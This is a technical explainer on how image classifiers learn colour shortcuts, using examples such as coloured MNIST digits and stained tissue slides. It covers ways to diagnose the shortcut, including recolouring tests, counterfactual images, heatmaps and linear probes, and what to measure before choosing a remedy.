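# Removing a colour shortcut from an image classifier: diagnosis first, then reweighting, adversarial training, augmentation and repair

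## How a classifier comes to rely on colour

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes. During training, an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters to minimise the average loss over a set of labelled images, where the loss measures how far the network's output is from the label. This is *standard training*, known in research papers as empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It does not distinguish the property people had in mind when they labelled the images from any other property that correlates with the label. If most images of one class are reddish and most images of the other are greenish, the network can reach a low loss using hue alone.

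A *colour shortcut* is a decision rule that uses colour, works on the training data, and fails when colour no longer predicts the label. Other features can serve as shortcuts too. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cite classifiers that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph and wolves by the snow behind them. Such faults are easy to miss because validation images usually come from the same collection as the training images and contain the same correlation. Accuracy on them therefore stays high, and the fault appears only when the classifier is used on images from elsewhere.

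### Red and green digits

The usual controlled example comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), in which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a training penalty against such rules and built a dataset to test it. They started from MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, and gave digits 0 to 4 the preliminary label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the preliminary label 1. They then randomly flipped each label with probability 0.25 to produce the final label. Finally, they coloured each image red if its final label was 1 and green if it was 0, but randomly swapped the colour with probability 0.2 in one training set, 0.1 in a second training set and 0.9 in the test set.

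Shape therefore agrees with the final label in 75% of images everywhere. Colour agrees with it in 80% and 90% of the images in the two training sets, or 85% if they are equally large and one pools them, and in only 10% at test. The two random draws are independent, so the shares of the four possible cases follow by multiplication:

| Case | Share in training | Share at test |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape both point to the label | 63.75% | 7.5% |
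| Only colour points to the label | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Only shape points to the label | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Neither points to the label | 3.75% | 22.5% |

A classifier that uses only colour is right on 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images. One that uses only shape is right on 75% of both.

Combining colour with shape makes a classifier no more accurate on the training data than using colour alone. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the training images and shape in 75%. With two equally common classes, colour therefore adds ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 to the log-odds of the class it indicates, and shape adds ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. These contributions can be summed because the cues' errors are independent once the label is fixed. When the cues agree, the total is 2.83, which corresponds to a probability of 94%. When they disagree, the log-odds favour the class indicated by colour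 by 0.64, a probability of 65%. The most accurate classifier on the training data therefore follows colour in every disagreement, and shape only changes how confident it is. A larger network, a better optimiser or a million more images of the same kind would lead to the same rule. The classifier would follow shape instead only if colour agreed with the label in fewer than 75% of the training images.

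The measured results are close to this. Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks ten times and found an average accuracy of 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test. Training accuracy was above 85%, presumably because the networks memorised some of the noisy labels. A network would get the observed test accuracy, rather than 10%, if it followed shape in about one in nine of the images where shape and colour disagree. The same networks trained on greyscale copies of the images reached 73.5% in training and 73.0% at test. The 73.0% is the *ceiling* for this dataset, meaning the accuracy that the same architecture reaches when colour carries no information. It cannot rise much, since the label noise caps any shape-based classifier at 75%.

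### Aligned images, conflicting images and groups

An image is *aligned* if its colour is the one that usually goes with its label, and *conflicting* otherwise. The label here is the final one, so a handwritten 3 whose label the noise has flipped to 1 is aligned if it is red, the usual colour for label 1. The *alignment rate*, p, is the share of training images that are aligned, here 0.85. Computing it requires a *colour label* for each image, which records the image's colour separately from its class label. A *group* is the set of all images with the same class label and the same colour label.

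Two classes and two colours make four groups. Of 10,000 pooled training images, half in each class, 4,250 would be red with label 1 and 4,250 green with label 0. The conflicting groups, green with label 1 and red with label 0, would have 750 images each.

Overall accuracy hides how a classifier performs in the small groups, so Delzer and Bender report two other figures. *Average group accuracy* is the mean of the groups' accuracies, with every group counted equally whatever its size, and *worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of them. The colour rule gets every aligned image right and every conflicting image wrong, so its overall training accuracy is 85%, but its average group accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing, and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The shape rule is 75% accurate in all four groups, so it scores 75% on both measures. Delzer and Bender treat the average as the main target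 because it requires no assumption about which group matters more. Someone who deploys a classifier may well disagree, especially if the conflicting images come from sick patients.

### When shape is the better cue and colour still wins

Colour is the more predictive cue in these digits because of label noise, which many other versions leave out. Some keep all ten digits as separate classes and give each its own colour. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) returns to two classes, with 95% of the digits 0 to 4 in red, 5% of the digits 5 to 9 in red, and the rest in blue. Shape then predicts the label in every image and colour predicts it in 95% of them, so a classifier could fit the training data perfectly without using colour.

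Lim and colleagues measure how well a cue predicts the class by its *predictability*, the average product of class and cue across images when each is coded as +1 or −1. In their digits, colour matches the class in 95% of images and so scores 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, while shape scores 1. In the noisy digits of *Invariant Risk Minimization*, colour is more predictive than shape, scoring 0.70 against 0.50.

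Networks still learn to use colour in the noise-free setting. Delzer and Bender give an example in which half the images of the digit 0 are red and every other image in the dataset is white. For each zero, they computed a heatmap of what had contributed to the network's decision, then grouped the heatmaps by similarity. This produced two clusters, which they interpret as two strategies, with the network classifying red zeros by colour and white zeros by shape. The network had evidently learned the shape of a zero but still used colour when the zero was red.

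A colour shortcut can have two different origins. In the noisy digits, it comes from the data and the objective, because colour is the best predictor of the training labels and even a learner that minimised the loss perfectly would use it. In the noise-free digits, the objective favours shape, so the explanation must come from how networks learn. Training accuracy does not distinguish the two cases, because a large network can classify the aligned images by colour, memorise the few conflicting ones, and make no training errors.

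### An experiment with equally good cues

To isolate what learning itself contributes, researchers have to make the cues equally predictive and see which of them the network uses. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* with DSprites, a set of simple shapes on a black background, to which they added four colours. They used three classes and four cues: colour, shape, scale and orientation. In the training set, each class had its own value of every cue, so a network could solve the task completely using any one cue.

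The test set contained all combinations of cues, for instance the colour of class 3 on the shape of class 2 at the size of class 1. The network's answer to such an image shows which cue it used. Scimeca and colleagues scored the answers once per cue, each time as if that cue defined the correct class, and averaged over all combinations. A network that uses colour alone scores 100% when colour defines the class and one third when any other cue does, because each other cue indicates the same class as colour in a third of the combinations.

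Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a 20-layer convolutional residual network and a vision transformer, ten times each from different starting points. Colour scored near 100% in all three architectures. In the fully connected network and the transformer, the other cues scored 33.3%, so these networks used almost nothing but colour. The residual network also used some scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour from the set of cues, scale took its place.

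Their explanation is that colour is simple to compute. They trained residual networks of varying width on each cue alone and recorded how many parameters a network needed to get its training error below 1%. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were too few for orientation. This ranking matches the order in which the residual network used the cues. The explanation draws on earlier theory, which holds that far more of a network's possible parameter settings compute a simple function than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a setting that computes a simple function.

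A second experiment fits this account. Scimeca and colleagues took networks that relied on one cue, shifted their parameters by a random amount and retrained them on the ambiguous data. Networks that had relied on colour did so again even after large shifts, while those that had relied on shape, scale or orientation came to rely more on colour as the shift grew.

The parameter count is only a proxy for theoretical simplicity, which cannot be computed. Flat patches of pure colour on black are also about as easy as colour cues get, so a faint colour cast over a busy photograph might rank lower. The experiment does show that a classifier can rely on colour instead of shape even when colour predicts the label no better.

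### Why the majority pattern dominates

Lim and colleagues study the question through training dynamics, using the neural tangent kernel. This is a table with one entry for each pair of training images, which records how strongly a training step on one image changes the network's output on the other. The table's eigenvectors are patterns of output across the training set, and each has an eigenvalue λ. In very wide networks with a squared-error loss, the remaining error along a pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

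For a linear network, the entry for two images is proportional to the inner product of their pixel values. If red and blue occupy separate channels and the background is black, the inner product of a red 3 and a blue 3 is zero, while that of a red 3 and a red 7 is positive if their strokes overlap. Colour does so well because images are similar first by colour under this measure, and the difference between a red 3 and a red 7 corresponds to a small eigenvalue.

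The analysis then treats the data as clusters, large ones for the aligned images and small ones for the conflicting images. Suppose that the cluster centres are at right angles and have length 1, that cluster k holds a share π of the images, and that the average variance within clusters is s. The eigenvalue for that cluster's direction is s + π, and the direction's weight in the fully trained network is π/(s + π) in absolute value. With an alignment rate of 0.95, two clusters have π = 0.475 and two have π = 0.025. If s is 0.1 (an illustrative value), the eigenvalues are 0.575 and 0.125, so the network fits the aligned clusters almost five times as fast. The final weights are 0.83 and 0.20, and training for longer does not close that gap. Reducing the variance within clusters would narrow it, since both weights exceed 0.96 when s = 0.001.

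Real networks are not linear, so Lim and colleagues also tested a pretrained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on photographs of birds and of faces. They defined the *availability* of a labelling as its alignment with the top eigenvectors, which indicates how easily a network learns it. In both datasets, the shortcut labellings had higher availability than the true labels, although they were less predictive. The team chose the shortcut labellings by inspecting the network's predictions, so the two were bound to agree, and only the comparison of availability is new information.

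The theory also does not fully explain why classifiers still preferred colour in the experiment of Scimeca and colleagues, where no cue had a majority. In the theory, shortcuts have large eigenvalues chiefly because of the number of aligned images. The size of the cue may matter too. When Lim and colleagues marked digits with a small corner patch as the shortcut, its availability rose as the patch grew from one pixel to seven by seven. Colour covers the whole digit, which may make it more available in the same way.

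### Colour in pretrained models

Image models do not always rely heavily on colour. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) compared the accuracy of twenty people and a range of networks on 800 photographs from 16 everyday categories, shown in colour and in greyscale. People kept 99.9% of their accuracy without colour. A ResNet-50, the 50-layer relative of the networks above, kept 92.4%, and CLIP, a vision-language model that learns from images paired with text, kept 98.4%. The lowest value was 85.9%, for the small network MobileNetV3. A ResNet-50 already classified most of the photographs with high confidence, so harder images might show a larger loss.

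Colour matters little in these photographs because it carries little information about the category. It matters more where the training data make it useful. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026), the success rates of a robot-control model that works from camera images fell to near zero on greyscale input. Burgert and colleagues found that removing colour also reduced performance substantially on most of the medical datasets they tried. Part of that loss may come from removing information that the task requires, since colour is often part of a medical diagnosis. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that the drop in accuracy after suppressing a cue reflects both how much the model relied on the cue and how much class information the suppression removed. The paper discusses shape and texture, but its argument also applies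 to greyscale.

### Pink and purple tissue

Pathologists stain tissue before viewing it under a microscope, and the shade varies between laboratories. Camelyon17 is a collection of stained lymph node slides, some with breast cancer metastases. The slides come from five laboratories according to *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025), though Delzer and Bender count four hospitals. Most machine-learning work uses small patches cut from the slides. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), each patch measures 96 × 96 pixels and counts as tumour if a pathologist marked any pixel in its central 32 × 32 square. The training set has 302,436 patches from three hospitals, and the test set has 85,054 from another. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark that includes this patch version, cites earlier work that identifies staining as the main difference between hospitals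 in similar collections.

The benchmark balances tumour and healthy patches and tests whether a classifier works on images from a hospital it has never seen. Delzer and Bender used its images to create a colour shortcut. They took pinkish images from one hospital and purplish images from another, and selected them so that the hospital correlated with the diagnosis. They think this could realistically happen by accident, since one hospital might mainly do preventive examinations and send in mostly healthy tissue, while another specialises in breast cancer. A classifier trained on both can then learn to predict the diagnosis from the colour of the images.

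Their main version has an alignment rate of 0.98, so with 800 training images, each of the two conflicting groups contains eight. A rule based only on the colour cast would be right on 98% of the training images, compared with 85% for colour in the digits, without using any information about cancer. In another version, the healthy images come equally from both hospitals, but 98% of the tumour images come from one. The cast is then a reliable sign only of healthy images. An image from the hospital with few tumours is almost certainly healthy (25 out of 26), whereas an image from the other shows a tumour in about two cases out of three. The colour rule alone is right on 74% of the training images in this version.

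## Testing whether the classifier uses colour

Delzer and Bender gave their validation images the same correlation as their training images, as usually happens in practice. Most of their datasets have 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric versions, which have two conflicting groups, 98% of the images are aligned, so each conflicting group has only two validation images. A rule based only on the shortcut would classify 196 of the 200 validation images correctly, so a perfect classifier would beat it by only two percentage points.

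They kept the sets this small because medical data are often scarce, and because earlier studies had mostly tested remedies with hundreds of conflicting images. On each dataset they trained an 18-layer residual network from random starting weights for up to 300 passes through the data, and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy. Only four of the 200 validation images could distinguish a shortcut rule from a correct one, so selecting by validation accuracy barely penalised shortcuts. The test sets were much larger, and the one for the Camelyon17 tissue images has 1,700 images in each of the four groups.

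The table gives the results, before any correction, for the four symmetric versions and for Follicles, a set of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles. In Follicles, the size of a follicle and its stage of maturity were already correlated in the data.

| Dataset | Class | Shortcut | Validation accuracy | Average group accuracy, test | Worst-group accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
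| CelebA Smiling | Smile | Opacity of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| CelebA Blond | Blond hair | Gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour | Colour cast | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Follicles | Maturity | Size | 89.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

The tissue classifier had the highest validation accuracy in the study, but it scored 55.3% on the balanced test set, where a rule based on the colour cast alone would score 50%. In its worst group, it classified fewer than one image in ten correctly. Its training accuracy was 100% in every group, so it had also fitted the 16 conflicting training images, but without learning anything from them that carried over to new ones.

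The validation accuracy of 99.0% came from two errors in 200 images. Both errors were in the same conflicting group, which had only two validation images, so its accuracy was 0%. Computing accuracy by group would have given a warning, but a weak one, because a classifier that is right half the time in a group has a one-in-four chance of getting both images wrong and the same chance of getting both right.

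In the asymmetric version of the tissue data, where the cast is a reliable sign only of healthy tissue, the fault was milder. Validation accuracy was 88.5%, balanced test accuracy 75.4% and worst-group accuracy 42.1%.

Even a large balanced test set cannot show that colour causes the errors, because slides from two hospitals can differ in more than their colour cast. Delzer and Bender found that a few images from the hospital with pinkish slides had a black bar across them, and in their symmetric sample all of these showed healthy tissue. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, make the same point about chest X-rays. If pacemakers often appear together with text markers, comparing accuracies cannot show which one a classifier uses. To attribute the errors to colour, one has to change only the colour.

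### The recolouring test

In a *recolouring test*, the tester runs the classifier on images it was not trained on, changes the colour of each image and runs the classifier again. The *flip rate* is the share of images whose prediction changes.

With red and green digits, the tester can swap the red and green channels, which turns a red 3 into a green 3 with the same strokes in the same place. A classifier that uses only colour changes its prediction on every image, and one that uses only shape never does. Arjovsky and colleagues did not run this test, but their test accuracy suggests that their networks would probably change their predictions on about 89% of images. In each pair of original and recoloured digits, colour and shape indicate different classes in exactly one image. The prediction stays the same only if the network classifies that image by shape, which the accuracy suggests happened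 in about one case in nine.

Recolouring also makes up for the shortage of conflicting images. The tissue validation set has only four, but recolouring its 196 aligned images would produce 196 more. The tester does not need class labels to compute the flip rate, because the test compares one prediction with another.

Swapping the red and green channels can change brightness as well as hue. The usual greyscale conversion weights red by 0.299 and green by 0.587, so a pure green digit comes out almost twice as bright as a pure red one. A network that used brightness and ignored hue could change its predictions when the channels are swapped, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it used hue. Scaling the green down from 255 to 130 makes the greyscale brightness equal, but it also lowers the raw channel values, and a network may respond to that instead. Running both versions takes little compute,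 and if the predictions flip in both, brightness is an unlikely explanation.

For tissue, a tester can convert each patch to a colour space that separates lightness from hue, then shift the average hue to that of the other hospital while leaving lightness unchanged, so that brightness and contrast stay fixed. Shifting the average is better than giving every pixel the same hue, which would erase the difference between the purple-stained cell nuclei and their pink surroundings. A classifier that uses this difference is using real information about the tissue.

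The flip rate can miss a dependence on colour because it counts only changes of class. Suppose that colour agreed with the label in 70% of the noisy training digits instead of 85%. Shape, which agrees with the label in 75%, would then be the stronger cue, and the most accurate classifier would follow it whenever the two disagreed, giving a flip rate of zero. Yet the classifier's probability for the class indicated by shape would be 87.5% when colour agreed and 56% when it disagreed, so colour would still have a large effect on its confidence. The change in predicted probability is therefore worth recording alongside the flip rate.

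With more than two classes, the tester can also check which class the classifier predicts when the colour changes. In the version of the digits where each of the ten has its own colour, for example, the tester can give a 3 the usual colour of a 7. A prediction of 7 then matches the colour, a prediction of 3 matches the shape, and any other prediction matches neither. If many predictions match neither, the new colour may have disrupted the network without acting as a cue for a class. Scimeca and colleagues scored their combinations of cues on the same principle.

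With two classes, every answer on an image whose colour and shape disagree follows one cue or the other. In the noisy digits, we have to count these images rather than the conflicting images, which are not quite the same set. Label noise makes both cues point to the wrong label in a quarter of the conflicting images, so the network's answers on that quarter don't show which cue it follows.

### A control that leaves colour alone

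Almost any alteration will flip some predictions, especially for images near the boundary between two classes. The tester therefore needs a control alteration that leaves hue unchanged, such as moving the image by a few pixels or adding grey noise, with its strength set so that the average pixel difference matches that of the recolouring. A flip rate of 60% after recolouring is much stronger evidence that the classifier uses colour if the control flips 5% of the images than if it flips 55%.

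*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) shows the value of a control. The shortcut in this study is the direction from which the X-ray was taken, rather than colour. X-rays are usually taken back to front for patients who can stand, and commonly front to back for those who cannot. The task was to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The researchers assembled ten training sets in which the view predicted effusion increasingly strongly. In the set with the weakest link, 18% of the back-to-front images and 10% of the front-to-back images showed effusion. In the set with the strongest link, 81% and 0.6% did.

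They trained classifiers on each set, used an image generator to produce a version of every test image in the other view, and measured the share of predictions that changed. That share rose from 11% at the weakest level of bias to 47% at the strongest, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between the two. As a control, they mirrored the original images, distorted them slightly and varied their colours and contrast. The share of predictions changed by these alterations stayed flat across the ten levels, so the more biased classifiers had not simply become more sensitive to any alteration.

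The effect was much harder to see in ordinary evaluation. On real test images, the AUC stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten levels. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with effusion above a random patient without it. A developer who saw only one of these values would have had no reason to suspect that the classifier was using the view.

The trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. The view still predicted effusion somewhat at the weakest level, so 11% is not a clean baseline. In a separate experiment by the same team, untreated classifiers changed 7% of their predictions at the weakest level and 59% at the strongest, but the 59% had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across five training runs. The control images did not pass through the generator, so they can't be used to measure how many predictions changed because of flaws in the generated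 images. However, the team used the same generator at all ten levels, so its flaws are unlikely to explain the rise.

This control would not work unchanged in a colour test, because it varies the colours itself. If the classifier depended on colour, the control would flip predictions too and hide part of the effect.

### When no simple rule can make the change

Some colour cues are objects in the picture. Photographs of skin lesions sometimes include a coloured calibration chart, and if the charts appear mostly beside harmless lesions, a classifier can learn to treat a chart as a sign that the lesion is harmless. Nauta and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, tested for this by inserting coloured charts into images. Weng and colleagues group this study with others that measure how such additions affect a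 model's confidence, and note that such patches are relatively easy to add or remove. An inserted chart adds both a new colour and a new object with an outline, so a grey chart of the same size and brightness would be the natural control for testing whether the colour matters.

Other changes, such as turning dark hair blond or removing a pacemaker from an X-ray, can't be made convincingly by applying a rule to pixel values. For these, researchers generate *counterfactuals*, which show how an image would have looked if one property had been different.

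FastDiME, the method of Weng and colleagues, makes counterfactual images with a diffusion model, a generator that learns to produce images by removing noise in many small steps. It adds noise to the original image and then removes it. At each step, a separate classifier trained to recognise the suspected shortcut pushes the image towards the opposite value, such as from "pacemaker" to "no pacemaker", while a penalty keeps the image close to the original. From halfway through, a mask confines the changes to the regions that already differ most from the original.

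DiME, an older method, ran a new generation at every step to get a clean image for the classifier. FastDiME instead uses the diffusion model's current estimate of the clean image, which cut the time for 1,000 face images from about twelve hours to 46 minutes. This makes it practical to test a whole dataset.

To check that their test responds to the strength of a shortcut, Weng and colleagues trained classifiers for an enlarged heart on three sets of chest X-rays, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the patients with the condition had a pacemaker. In the last set, having a pacemaker was unrelated to the condition. The researchers then removed or added a pacemaker in each test image. The predicted probability changed by 0.36 on average for the first classifier, 0.15 for the second and 0.12 for the third.

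The third figure is surprisingly high for an unbiased classifier, but the direction of the changes helps to explain it. For the most biased classifier, removing a pacemaker moved the average prediction by 0.40 one way, and adding one moved it by 0.26 the other way. For the unbiased classifier, the averages were only 0.01 and 0.02. Its predictions moved, but in no consistent direction, as one would expect if imperfect edits were adding noise. Such changes can hide a weaker shortcut. In skin images with ruler markings, the average change was almost the same at 75% (0.10) as at 50% (0.09), although the directions again helped to tell the two apart.

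A more serious problem arises when the generator learns from biased images. If most purple tissue in its training data contains a tumour, it may add signs of a tumour whenever it makes an image more purple. The classifier would then be right to change its answer, but the tester would wrongly count the change as evidence that it uses colour. Weng and colleagues reduced this risk by training the classifier that guides their medical edits only on images of diseased patients. They also rely on the mask, but a mask helps little with a colour cast, which covers the entire image. A simple recolouring rule is safer where one exists.

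Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, address another source of false flips. Their generator encodes a photograph of a face as a list of numbers, then rebuilds it with an attribute such as hair colour or skin tone changed. Rebuilding always introduces some errors, even when no attribute is changed, so they compare the prediction for the altered face with the prediction for a rebuilt but unaltered face. Both images then contain much the same reconstruction errors. Xing and colleagues could have used this comparison to close the gap in their control.

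Using this comparison, Dash and colleagues found that a classifier trained to predict whether a face is attractive depended on skin and hair colour. The classifier showed no such bias for wearing a necklace, which makes it less likely that their edits flip predictions whichever attribute they change.

### Why a heatmap is not enough

Many developers would begin with a heatmap instead. Delzer and Bender make theirs with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the network's output score. The method divides each neuron's share of the score among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed, until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the original score, so the heatmap shows where in the image all of the score came from.

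Heatmap methods identify which pixels contribute most to a decision but not how they influence it, as Hinns and Martens (2024) point out in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*. A heatmap therefore doesn't show what the network used at a highlighted place. This makes it almost useless for the coloured digits. The strokes carry both the colour and the shape, and the rest of the image is black, so the strokes will be bright in the heatmap whether the network uses colour or shape. A colour cast is no easier to detect with a heatmap, because it is present in every pixel, including those that show a tumour.

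Heatmaps work much better when the shortcut occupies its own region of the image. In Delzer and Bender's images of smiling faces, the watermark is in the bottom right corner, and their heatmaps clearly mark both that corner and the mouth. Even then, someone has to look through many images, since a shortcut may affect only some of them. Weng and colleagues add that different explanation methods can give different but equally plausible explanations for the same prediction.

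### Combining many explanations

Hinns and Martens respond to both problems by editing parts of each image and counting how often the predicted class changes. Their method divides each image into named parts, such as "grass" or "watermark", and edits one part at a time. A *counterfactual frequency table* then lists, for each name, how many of these edits changed the predicted class across the dataset.

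The edit determines what such a table measures. If the edit changes the colour of part of an image, the method becomes a recolouring test that also shows where the relevant colour is. Hinns and Martens demonstrated this on images of digits, with a different background colour for each of the ten classes. A small convolutional network reached almost 100% accuracy on both the training and the test images. When they changed each background to the colour of the next class, the background had a frequency of 100% in the table for all ten digits.

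That is the expected result, but the test was easy. Each image had only one part to edit, and a few lines of code could find it by looking for the most common pixel value. The percentage is also ambiguous. In the paper's introductory example, it means the share of successful edits that involved a given part. With only one kind of part, that share is 100% whether the edit flips the prediction for every image or just a few, so a table like this should also report the flip rate.

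On photographs, the method needs a second model to find and name the parts. A widely used set of labels has 133 categories, but none for watermarks. A colour cast covers the whole image, so the tester would have to treat the image as one part, which amounts to an ordinary recolouring test.

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups images whose heatmaps are similar. It separated red zeros from white zeros in Delzer and Bender's example. The method computes a heatmap hᵢ for each image i and gives each pair of images a similarity of exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Usually it keeps only the similarities between near neighbours. From these it derives a few coordinates for each image, so that images with similar heatmaps lie close together. A standard clustering algorithm, or a person looking at a plot, can then pick out the groups.

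SpRAy can partly avoid the problem of colour and shape occupying the same pixels by comparing the relevance of units in a deeper layer instead of heatmaps of the image. Colour and shape may activate different units there. Hinns and Martens object that SpRAy still depends on position and works best when the shortcut always appears in the same place. This limitation matters more for a watermark than for a colour cast.

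The red zeros were a favourable case, since half of the zeros were red and the colour was unmistakable. Delzer and Bender then tried SpRAy on their harder datasets, where a conflicting group made up ten of the 500 training and validation images in its class. It recovered the groups almost perfectly on Squares, with its bright and dark backgrounds. On the symmetric tissue data, it found no usable division of the healthy images, but it flagged 11 tumour images as conflicting, eight of them correctly. The images with the black bar stood out more than the genuine conflicting ones, and the clusters tended to form around them. On the faces with gender as the shortcut, SpRAy produced no reliable groups and often sorted the images by background colour.

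These results probably make the method look better than it is, because Delzer and Bender knew which groups they were looking for. The automatic clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups, so they drew the boundaries by hand after trying many settings. They doubt that someone without prior knowledge of the shortcut could have done the same. SpRAy can still point to a possible cue that nobody had thought of, as it did with the black bars and the background colours. But finding a cluster doesn't prove that the classifier uses the cue, and not finding one isn't evidence that it ignores colour.

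### Encoding, dependence and errors

Tests for shortcuts can provide evidence that the network *encodes* colour, that its predictions *depend* on colour, or that this dependence *causes errors*. These are different claims, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

A network encodes colour if a simple classifier trained on its *features*, the numbers it computes from an image just before its output, can predict whether the image was red or green. This is weak evidence of a shortcut, because a network can carry information that it does not use. The *last layer* of a two-class network turns the features into a score by multiplying them by a set of weights w and adding up the results. If recolouring an image changes its features by d, the score changes by w·d. Colour is easy to decode when d is large and consistent, but if d is also at right angles to w, then w·d is zero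 and recolouring does not change the prediction.

Delzer and Bender describe a measure based on this idea. It takes images of a single class, finds the direction v in the features that separates one colour from the other, and multiplies v by the gradient of the class score with respect to the features. The result estimates how strongly the score responds to a small step along v. The images must come from a single class because colour and class are correlated, so with both classes v would partly point in the direction of shape.

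A recolouring test with a control gives more direct evidence that the classifier depends on colour than changing an estimated direction inside the network, because it changes the image itself. If there are only two classes and recolouring does not alter the true one, then whenever the prediction flips, the classifier is wrong on one of the two versions of the image.

The number of errors a colour-dependent classifier makes in use depends on how often colour fails to match the class there. In the training population of the noisy digits, depending on colour reduces errors, because colour agrees with the label more often than shape does. A tissue classifier that used only the colour cast would misclassify 2% of images if the two hospitals kept their present mix of patients, and half of them if both began to send equal numbers of healthy and diseased samples. Test accuracy may also fail to reveal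 a dependence that people would object to. If the annotators who judged the attractiveness of faces favoured pale skin, a classifier could agree with their labels more often by depending on skin colour.

Conversely, a classifier can make many errors on conflicting images for reasons other than colour, as the black bars show. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI Using Shortcut Testing*, Brown and colleagues (2023) use experiments to relate how strongly a model encodes an attribute to its performance. Weng and colleagues describe the procedure as retraining a model several times with an extra output that predicts the suspected attribute, to control how strongly the model encodes it. To test for colour, one would train some versions to make colour easier to decode from the features and others to make it harder, then compare the accuracy of the groups in each version. If the gap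 between aligned and conflicting images widens as colour becomes easier to decode, colour is probably responsible for at least part of it. If the gap stays the same, the cause is more likely to be something else. The test requires several training runs, colour labels and enough conflicting images to measure the gap, but no recoloured images.

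## What else must be measured before choosing a remedy

A classifier that depends on colour may have no better feature to use. Shape may be too hard to learn from the available images, the network may have discarded it during training, or there may be too few images in which shape and colour indicate different classes. These problems call for different remedies, and no debiasing method can fix some of them. Most of the checks take little effort compared with tuning a remedy that cannot work.

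### The ceiling and the recovered share

The developer finds the ceiling by training the same architecture on the same task with colour made useless as a cue, then measuring its test accuracy. For the noisy digits in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, the greyscale ceiling of 73.0% is close to the limit set by the label noise, so shape was learnable. If the greyscale networks had reached only 55%, the main problem would have been that shape was hard to learn. A debiasing method stops a network from using colour but doesn't make shape easier to learn, so the developer would need more images, cleaner labels or a network better suited to the task.

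The ceiling also lets us judge a remedy by its *recovered share*, which is the accuracy the remedy gains divided by the gap between the ceiling and the accuracy before the remedy, all measured on the same test set. The penalty in the same paper raised test accuracy from 17.1% to 66.9%, so its recovered share is (66.9 − 17.1)/(73.0 − 17.1) = 49.8/55.9, or 89%.

A gain is hard to interpret without a ceiling. Suppose a remedy raised the balanced test accuracy of the tissue classifier from 55.3% to 75%. If the ceiling were 78%, the remedy would have recovered 87% of the possible gain, and further work on colour would achieve little. If the ceiling were 95%, it would have recovered only about half. The recovered share becomes unreliable when the gap between the starting accuracy and the ceiling is small. With a gap of three points, a chance difference of one point changes the share by 33 percentage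 points.

Greyscale conversion is the simplest way to stop a classifier from using colour, and it keeps every training image. However, brightness can still reveal the original colour, because the usual conversion leaves green digits brighter than red ones. Adding the red and green channels together avoids this. Tissue slides are harder to correct, because those from one hospital may also be darker or have more contrast.

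The alternative is to train on colour-balanced data, with equal numbers of images in every group. Delzer and Bender used networks trained on balanced versions of their data in place of a human expert in one of their remedies. A developer with only the biased data can rarely balance it by discarding images. The 800 tissue images include eight in each conflicting group, so a balanced subset would have 32 images, and a network trained on it would probably do badly even if the task were easy. If there is a simple rule for recolouring the images, applying it at random across all 800 gives balanced data without discarding any.

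*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) uses two reference models for the coloured digits: greyscale networks and networks that receive only the colour. The accuracy of the colour-only networks measures how well the shortcut works by itself. If a classifier does no better than a colour-only network in any group, it has probably learned little besides colour that it can use on new images.

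### Reading shape from the frozen features

A high ceiling shows that the architecture can learn shape, but not that the biased network has done so. The developer can check this by training a linear classifier, or *linear probe*, to predict shape from the frozen network's features. Colour and shape must be unrelated in the images used for this, or the probe could predict shape from colour. For the noisy digits, the probe should predict whether the handwritten digit is below 5 rather than the final label, because noise in that label would limit the probe's accuracy.

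Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used such probes to find out which properties of an image networks keep. They generated 100,000 images, each showing one object at a random position and angle, with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on tasks with seven classes. The probes could read all three properties well above chance from the upper layers of even untrained networks with random weights. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture.

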